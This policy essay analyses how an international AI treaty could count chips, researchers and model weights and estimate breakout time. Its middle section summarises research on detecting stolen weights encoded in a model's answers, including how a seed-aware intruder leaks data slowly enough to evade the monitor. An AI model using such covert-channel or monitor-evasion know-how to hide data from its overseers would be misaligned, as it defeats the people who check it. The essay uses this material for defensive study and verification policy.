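If nobody can prove how many copies exist, the parties can at least try to keep them few and in known places. Most people discuss the security of model weights using a scale from RAND's report. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND researchers defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
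|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
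| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight layers |

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to give no more than a few dozen people access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

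Companies have claimed less than that. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data, to protect its most capable model. The controls were aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and the company did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted it. This level of protection is closest to SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become rarer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, starts to set out requirements for data centres at the highest level. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a frontier developer meets them.

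According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. A treaty partner would also worry about undeclared copies made with the owner's consent. RAND's security levels describe how well a company can keep outsiders away from its weights, but a government that wanted an undeclared copy could authorise one. High security could also hinder verification, because a rival's inspectors work for the kind of state that SL5 is meant to keep out. Good security can still stop other parties from stealing a model, which keeps a list of its holders accurate for longer.

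Another option is to make stolen copies useless. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark lists tying models to hardware, so that they run only on certain machines, as one possible control. One way to do this is confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, although it was not ready for commercial use in 2024. If it worked, inspectors could focus less on counting encrypted copies and more on the chips that could decrypt them. It would not help with any copy that someone had already decrypted.

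### How fast could weights leave?

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it out through a connection that carries one kilobit per second would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years.

| Total outflow | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours and 13 minutes |

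The limit has to apply to the whole site. If 10,000 servers were each allowed to send one kilobit per second, together they could send out a terabyte in just over nine days.

One kilobit per second carries about 125 characters of plain text each second, which would be plenty for the verdicts from an inspectors' auditing room but far too little for a commercial service. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the example of an operator that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, or about 93 megabits per second. This difference may be why RAND's experts had a heated debate about output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be both ineffective and very disruptive.

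Plan A has the same difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's figure of decades to copy a model out of the plan's licensed data centres implies very slow connections. Copying a one-terabyte model would take at least 20 years only if data left at no more than about 13 kilobits per second. Yet the plan also has these data centres serve AI to the whole world. Both could be true only if inspectors could account for nearly all the outgoing traffic, so that a thief could hide data only in the tiny remainder.

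A slow connection also protects weights much better than it protects algorithmic insights, which RAND considers far harder to contain. A page describing a new training method could pass through the one-kilobit connection in under a minute.

### Finding stolen weights in a model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues tried to measure how small that remainder could be. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random. An intruder who controlled the server could use those picks to encode pieces of the weights in answers that still read normally.

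The random numbers, however, come from a formula with a known starting value, the seed. A second, trusted server with the same question and seed should make the same picks, apart from small rounding differences. This is a form of replay, used here to detect theft. It takes less server time than producing the answer did, because the second server can process the finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. The second server also needs to check only a sample of the answers.

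With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an unchecked token could carry up to about 17 bits of stolen data (log₂ 150,000). In the experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at about 2 per cent of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, it could carry one bit, for an average of 0.02 bits per token over the whole text, or about 0.1 per cent of the maximum.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an intruder could get out less than 0.5 per cent of what would otherwise be possible. In their example of an operator with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. With ten times the traffic, it would take about 20 days. The method detects theft but does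 not stop it, so the operator would still have to hold back suspicious answers or slow down the users who receive them.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the headline result suggests. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻² per cent in another, a hundredfold difference. If the rate applies to each token independently, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at the lower figure, and more than 99 per cent would at the higher one.

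Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, ran into this in practice. The original method doesn't specify how to combine evidence from many tokens, so they had it raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. Used this way, the method raised alarms on nearly all the honest traffic and missed the simpler of two simulated attacks every time. This is a harsh way to apply the rule, but Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so it is hardly a rival's attempt to make the original method look weak.

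Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at one, rises when answers contain more unusual mismatches than honest traffic normally would, and triggers an alarm at 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent however long the monitor runs, provided future traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set up the monitor. In 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, the monitor detected the simpler attack every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm.

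The detector did less well against an intruder who knew the seed. With Qwen3-32B, it always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers vary more, it never caught a slightly faster leak of 0.030 bits per token, though the test stopped after 250 answers and longer monitoring might have caught it. At 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, assuming that is roughly 250 billion tokens, this leak would take almost three years to carry out a terabyte, but it could carry out a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that such slow leaks could still give away small secrets.

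### Published weights

None of this applies to weights that a developer has published. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model, and a register could record only that anyone might have the model.

How much this matters depends on how good the open-weight models are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (May 2026) found that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The gap averaged 8 points, similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

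Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. The post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its own data as imperfect. This could happen if some developers had tuned their models to the public tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's index, the lag would be nearly eight months.

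Even eight months is short compared with the 25 years it would take to send out a terabyte at 10 kilobits per second. A data centre could keep a model's weights secure for decades, but a public model of similar ability might appear within the year. Guarding the closed model would still delay the spread of that ability, and the delay would last longer if developers of public models stopped publishing new weights or fell further behind. This comparison does not show how much either kind of model would shorten a breakout.

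### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples to improve smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

Distillation can transfer much of a model's skill without moving any of its weights. If each of DeepSeek's examples had been 20,000 characters long, the set would have totaled 16 gigabytes, which the operator in the earlier example would send out in 23 minutes. Checking the answers against a trusted server would not help, because distillation works with genuine answers. The new model also has its own hash and often a different design, so a register of hashes would not connect it to the model it learned from.

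RAND treats distillation as a separate way to obtain a model's abilities and says that security elsewhere cannot make up for failing to guard against it. Its SL3 measures include limiting the number of queries from each set of login details. Under a treaty, developers could also declare which models' outputs they had trained on, and inspectors could check these declarations against the training records. Distillation still requires chips and usually a capable starting model, and the new model may perform worse than the original on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

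### Ending open-weight releases

Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would no longer let large companies train new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search computers for the old ones. The main reason for the ban is that a company can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it, but can't do either once people have downloaded the weights. The ban might also give up less than it seems to, because recent open-weight models cost upwards of $100 million to train, and companies may not want to give away one that costs $10 billion.

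In return, the plan's requirement to publish research would let any company with similar computing power train a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that under the plan about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Power would then be less concentrated than if one or two companies held the only good models. A rival would learn more about what those companies could build by counting their chips than by listing their weights.

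Scott Alexander, who wrote the account, is less confident about the exchange. He calls the ban a real loss of freedom and worries that a government might adopt it but drop the duty to publish algorithms. He also isn't sure that people could turn to foreign services instead, since the United States could order foreign companies to block American users and they would probably comply.

Many companies oppose restrictions on open weights altogether. A letter dated 24 July and published by Microsoft (2026) argues that the United States needs open models to encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter addresses possible American restrictions and does not name Plan A, but its reasoning applies to both. The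 "AI latency" that Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend for Europe, for example, would begin with open-weight models trained by someone else.

The letter also argues that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them. The evidence on security supports this. But a stolen model usually goes to one party, which has reason to keep it secret, whereas publishing a model makes it available to everyone at once.

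*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers choose from several degrees of openness instead of releasing everything or nothing. A developer might give the weights to approved laboratories but not to the public. This would preserve some of the benefits of open research, and a register could still list everyone who holds the weights. It would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from, and a single leak would make the model public for good.

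## How much warning would the counts give?

A rival that has counted a state's chips, researchers and models still has to work out the state's breakout time and how much of that time would be left as warning. It can convert chips into days with simple arithmetic, but it can't do the same for researchers or model weights, even though either can change the answer more than the chips do.

### From chips to days

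For a model trained from scratch:

training time = required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

If each chip delivered 40 per cent of its rated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 10,000 H100s would need about three days for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, and about 290 days for one of 10²⁶. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A rival that took 30 days to notice a run would have about 260 days left to respond to the longer one, but the shorter one would already have finished.

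The assumption of 40 per cent utilisation can be checked against DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek reported that training it took 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are about as fast as H100s. Scher and colleagues put the total compute at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, the formula would have predicted 42 days, which is close enough for a rival's purposes.

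The required FLOP is a much larger source of error. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take a ninth of that in two years, and the same 10,000 chips will train it in about 32 days. If detection takes 30 days, the warning time falls from 260 days to two.

### How fast does the required compute fall?

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about 3 to 60 times. Most come from looking for models that match an earlier model's test scores with less training compute. The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

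The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, the author drew a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute used to reach it. The median line gave a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average of the lines gave 60-fold. For the following year the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

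Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and explains why such estimates deserve only limited trust. Some of the trend lines are fitted to only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a gain of 244 million times in a year. Developers also tune some models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

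*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. It calculates that the improvements that help equally at every scale added up to a gain of only 2.6 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 per cent a year. The calculation is based on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for which researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular improvements. Most of the gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, and both help large training runs far more than small ones. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude.

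The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column gives the time until someone could match it without exceeding a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Training time on 10,000 H100s in two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements that help at every scale | 1.09 times | 8 months | More than 50 years |
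| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 32 days | 4.2 years |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 times | 3 days | 2 years |
| MIRI's median line | 16 times | 27 hours | 20 months |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60 times | 2 hours | 13½ months |

The right row depends partly on what the state is trying to build. The highest estimates measure catching up, or reaching a level another developer has already reached. Catching up is easier because the newcomer can use distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that distillation cannot produce a model better than the best one available to learn from. A state trying to copy a rival's existing system might therefore benefit from something like the higher rates, but one trying to surpass every existing system should expect slower gains.

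A treaty could also change the rate. If the gains depend on scale, they may shrink once training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms eventually bring no further gains without more training compute. It also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because the runs kept getting larger. Under a treaty, they would have good reason to look for methods suited to small runs.

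If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²³ after two years to keep blocking the same models. If it falls 60-fold a year, the limit would have to drop to less than 3 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 could perform in eight days. No inspectorate could enforce that, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. The 60-fold rate is not a forecast for two whole years, but a treaty whose limit works only at threefold a year has little margin for faster progress.

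### Starting from existing weights

The formula assumes that training starts from nothing, but a state that already has a good model can skip most of it. If the prohibited system needs 10²⁶ FLOP from scratch and an existing model could be turned into it with 1 per cent of that compute, the 10,000 H100s would need three days instead of 290. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, because the amount depends on which skill is missing and how good the starting model is. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, which these chips could reach in seven hours.

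A state that already holds the prohibited weights, because it trained the model before the treaty or stole it, needs no training time. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a count of the state's chips would show how many copies it could run at once but would give almost no warning before it ran the first one.

For this reason Barnett argues that governments should prevent the most dangerous models from being trained, instead of relying on containing them later, which would mean monitoring even small clusters. The argument also implies that a warning is more useful during training than afterward, because a rival that discovers an unfinished run can still try to stop it, while one that discovers a finished model has to assume that copies exist.

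### Before training begins

The formula also leaves out all the work before the run, from choosing a design to preparing the data. Experienced people can greatly shorten this work, which extra chips speed up only a little. Staff still have to keep the run going once it starts, but its speed depends mainly on the hardware. A count of skilled researchers is therefore mostly evidence of how long preparation would take, and it will become less reliable if AI agents take over more of the engineering.

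The need to prepare lengthens breakout time, but it adds to warning time only if a rival can see the preparation. Most of the proposed agreements would allow small experiments, so a state could do much of its preparation legally and decide later whether to break out. Recruitment may be more visible. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to move top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because so few people can advance the frontier of AI.

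Construction is easier to see and to time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a site of about a gigawatt allows 12 months. These times matter for a state that has to build a new data centre, such as one outside the agreement that has just bought its first large stock of chips. Finke proposes a notice period of four months for leaving the agreement, so that a party could withdraw and resume training before such an outsider caught up. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

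A state with large data centres already running would face no such delay. With a million H100s, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. Four months' formal notice would give its rivals far more warning than watching for the start of a secret run.

### A warning that shrinks during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how warning changes when two countries pause AI development but their stocks of chips keep growing. Its economic model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

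Now suppose both countries stop. The gap between their models stays the same, but compute doubles every six months. Research capacity doubles only once a year, because doubling the compute less than doubles the pace of research. A secret programme would therefore run faster the later in the pause it was launched. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, but inspectors who compared the two countries' best models would see no change.

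The leader needs to discover a secret programme before the follower overtakes it. In Gan's model, discoveries happen at random, at an average rate that depends on how much the countries spend on monitoring. If that rate is *m* per month and the follower needs *w* months to catch up, the chance of discovery in time is:

1 − e^(−*mw*)

This chance deters the follower only if it makes cheating no better than complying. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for a successful breakout, and 1.0 for an open race or for being caught cheating. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is then enough, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As *w* shrinks, *m* has to rise to keep the chance at 32 per cent.

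Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the assumed cost, monitoring can deter violations within that limit only while the follower's catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, deterrence would still be technically possible, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side.

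| Change to Gan's assumptions | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute and relies only on its own research | Never holds |

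Month 31.8 in the second row is when the model stops applying, not when deterrence fails. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 it would end before a secret programme could catch up.

The dates are much less reliable than the direction of change. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and takes the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The lag is plausible, since Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but the catch-up time is a judgement. Gan also assumes the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring and the values the countries place on survival and control, and says no evidence guides those values. When Gan replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

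The model also assumes that the agreement is lost once the follower overtakes the paused leader, although in the main example the leader would restart after 36 months and still reach the most advanced level first. A 32 per cent chance of discovery may be enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan's does, but a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time if someone tried it. A rival that wanted a 90 per cent chance of discovering the programme in time would need about six times as much monitoring.

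Gan's result depends on the growth of compute, so a treaty that froze each side's stock of chips would stop the effect it describes, but most of the main proposals would let the stock grow. A freeze would not help against better algorithms if researchers kept finding them during the pause.

### How long newcomers have taken

Recent entrants to the field give a rough idea of how long the whole process takes. xAI started in 2023 and released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of its day, in February 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that in March 2025 xAI's Colossus site had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips, which cost $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

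DeepSeek also started in 2023, and it released R1 about 18 months later, in January 2025. Training V3, the model R1 is built on, took less than two months on 2,048 chips, so the company spent nearly all of those 18 months on other things. It had named 223 authors on its papers by that spring. Epoch AI finds it unsurprising that R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, given how fast efficiency improves, especially if DeepSeek learned from other models' outputs.

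Moonshot AI, a third company founded in 2023, took a little over two years to release Kimi K2, one of the strongest open-weight models of mid-2025. It has not disclosed how many chips it used. There also seems to be no public count of training engineers at Moonshot or xAI to compare with DeepSeek's.

All three therefore needed between one and a half and two and a half years, with very different amounts of hardware. Many other companies started at about the same time and never came close, so a typical newcomer would take longer. The three could also hire openly, buy chips and cloud services, and read published research, which a secret project would find harder. But a government planning to break an agreement could take over an existing laboratory. The companies' histories are a fair guide to how long a state with chips but no experienced team would take. The United States or China, which have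 several such teams, would need much less time.

### Would a single index work?

Negotiators might prefer to combine chips, people and weights in one index of latent capability. A single number is easier to explain to a parliament and harder to evade by cutting one input while building up another. The nuclear agreement with Iran used a one-year breakout time in much the same way.

Gan's model offers some support for combining inputs. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, its compute and its lag affect the catch-up time only through one ratio, so extra compute can exactly offset a longer lag. A leader that is 4.9 months ahead of a rival with a quarter of its compute has the same time to respond as one that is 11.6 months ahead of a rival with equal compute. This equivalence no longer holds once knowledge diffuses between the countries, as it does in reality, because diffusion helps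 most while the gap is wide and compute matters most when the follower has nearly caught up.

People and chips are even harder to add together. Tadepalli criticises economic models that treat research as a single stock of effort, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each unit of compute, and is limited by whichever improves more slowly. An index that added the two would rise even if only one had improved.

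The same problem appears when comparing states. Suppose one state has a million H100s and no experienced team, and another has 100,000 H100s and a team that has trained frontier models. The first could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, but might need 18 months to prepare, as DeepSeek did. The second could start soon and finish in 29 days. An index based mainly on chips would rank the first state higher, even though the second could finish much sooner. A third state with eight H200s and a stolen copy of the prohibited model would score close to zero, but could be using the model the same day.

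One additive index would therefore be unsound. Breakout time is a better common unit, provided that the parties estimate it separately for each starting point, as the IAEA does for different nuclear materials. For a state with 10,000 H100s and a prohibited system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the estimates might look like this:

| Starting point | Today | In two years, at 3 times a year | In two years, at 10 times a year |
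|---|---|---|---|
| Has the prohibited weights | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Has a model that needs 1 per cent as much training | 3 days | 8 hours | 42 minutes |
| Has a team and working data centres | 290 days | 32 days | 3 days |
| Has a team but must build a data centre in four months | 14 months | 5 months | 4 months |

The parties would still have to agree on the efficiency rate and revise it every year or so, but they could see which input had changed and how much the disputed rate mattered.

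## Would rival states accept being counted?

Estimates of breakout time depend on information that rivals usually hide from each other, such as how many chips a state has and where it keeps them. A government might want to see its rival's information but refuse to share its own, even if it has no plan to cheat.

### When openness is dangerous

States have rarely agreed to limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because two requirements conflict. An agreement has to reveal enough about a state's arming for its rival to notice cheating, but not so much else that the rival gains a large military advantage. For example, inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles can also learn how to attack it.

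In their model, one state could secretly build weapons, and the other offers it better terms for abstaining. If we leave out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement without inspectors can last when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapons, and τ is the chance that the rival notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the cheater would gain from having the weapons, and k is the cost of the work.

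Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 0.5. The right-hand side, the expected profit from cheating, is 4.5. If satellites and spies have a 20 per cent chance of noticing, the left-hand side is 2.8, so the state does better by cheating. If inspectors could raise that chance to 60 per cent without changing anything else, the left-hand side would be 6.4 and the state would do better by complying.

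What inspectors learn can make an attack more attractive to their own government. If that government expects to gain more from attacking than from keeping the agreement, it will break the agreement, and a state that expects this won't let the inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers and only inspectors could detect the change. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. In Iraq, the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had some reason to fear inspectors.

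The trade-off can also become milder. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. It later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. The two countries signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

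Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power two years earlier, which fits the argument of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to a New Books Network summary, the book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible.

### Technologies in the "dead zone"

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how easily an observer can distinguish the military uses of 24 military technologies from their civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

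| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear power and bomb programmes use similar plants, but a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology. They did not mention any wider military risk, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

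Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom right-hand cell, which they call the "dead zone". In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because verifying a large model would probably require access to its algorithms and training data. Instead, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring distinct hardware or digital watermarks.

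This is a strong argument against a treaty that permits civilian AI and bans military AI. It is weaker against counting latent capability, because a chip adds to a state's capacity whatever its owner uses it for. The same chapter says that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised manufacturing, which is hard to reconcile with how few companies can make advanced chips. But even a simple count discloses some information, and the amount differs between compute, researchers and model weights.

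A rival could use a register of chips to learn how much computing power a state could mobilise, which sites support its military or intelligence agencies, and where to attack. This would be a serious disclosure, but it has precedents. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The risk grows when inspectors also check what the chips are doing, unless privacy-preserving tools let them do so without exposing the work.

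In 1921 British officials observed that as long as Germany had men of military age, other countries would have to regard them as potential soldiers. AI researchers pose a similar problem, because an engineer who trains commercial models could join a secret project without showing any sign of it beforehand. To learn more, inspectors would have to ask about current work, which could expose valuable methods and give a foreign intelligence service a chance to recruit. States are therefore likely to resist monitoring of researchers more than a count of chips, even though the monitoring would prove less.

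States could probably accept listing hashes of the model weights they declare, since the hashes reveal almost nothing about how the models work. But no major power is likely to allow a search for undeclared copies, because inspectors would need access to any computer that could store the file, including those in intelligence agencies and military headquarters.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and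 that neither came from a technical expert.

If a country had 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a bomb, three random inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but seismology could not determine what chance of detection was high enough. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

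Daley applies the lesson to a deliberately demanding hypothetical AI agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and would prohibit only undeclared or unmonitored runs. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if they didn't match.

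The agreement would not cap either side's models or chips, so latent capability could keep growing. It is meant to warn each side about what the other is training. Daley thinks both might want this if they expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. If the leader believes its lead could become permanent, it has little reason to give warning, and no monitoring technology will change that.

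Daley thinks a feedback loop could wreck the agreement even if the states have a shared interest. A state that fears spying restricts the data it shares. The gaps leave its rival uncertain, and the agreement's opponents in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better technology can make this worse, because an AI system that is good at spotting a prohibited run will also be good at extracting secrets from harmless records. Even summaries of chip use might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a rival could store the summaries until it had a better system to analyse them.

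Daley's answer is a requirement called filterability. The parties would need a way to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state would need a way to check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The missile sensor is a useful precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the INF Treaty banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

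An equally narrow measurement is much harder to find for a training run. Daley concedes that nobody has shown filterability to be possible against a determined state, and cites only a method for reducing leaks in six limited verification tasks. Filterability also could not restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Daley wants companies, agencies and independent scientists to start joint tests before negotiators commit to positions. Scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system, but AI would need much shorter cycles.

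### The case for denial

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should not seek such an agreement at all. They regard AI as a general-purpose capability that arms control was never designed to count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. States compete over computing time, weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg hold that inspectors can't verify any of these and treaties can't cap them.

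They also argue that the burden would be unequal. American courts and regulators would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party could excuse Chinese companies from complying. China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain from slowing everyone else while it caught up. Inspections could make the imbalance worse, because a party willing to cheat would learn about its rival's systems while hiding its own.

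Dodge and Hochberg use the Treaty of Versailles as their historical example. Other governments knew that Germany was violating it but did nothing that would make Germany stop. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to use their control of chips, manufacturing tools and expertise to deny these to China. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it last ten.

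Denying China chips through an export ban has one advantage over a treaty. It leaves China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, even if smugglers get some through. If China evades a treaty, the United States may be keeping a promise that China has broken.

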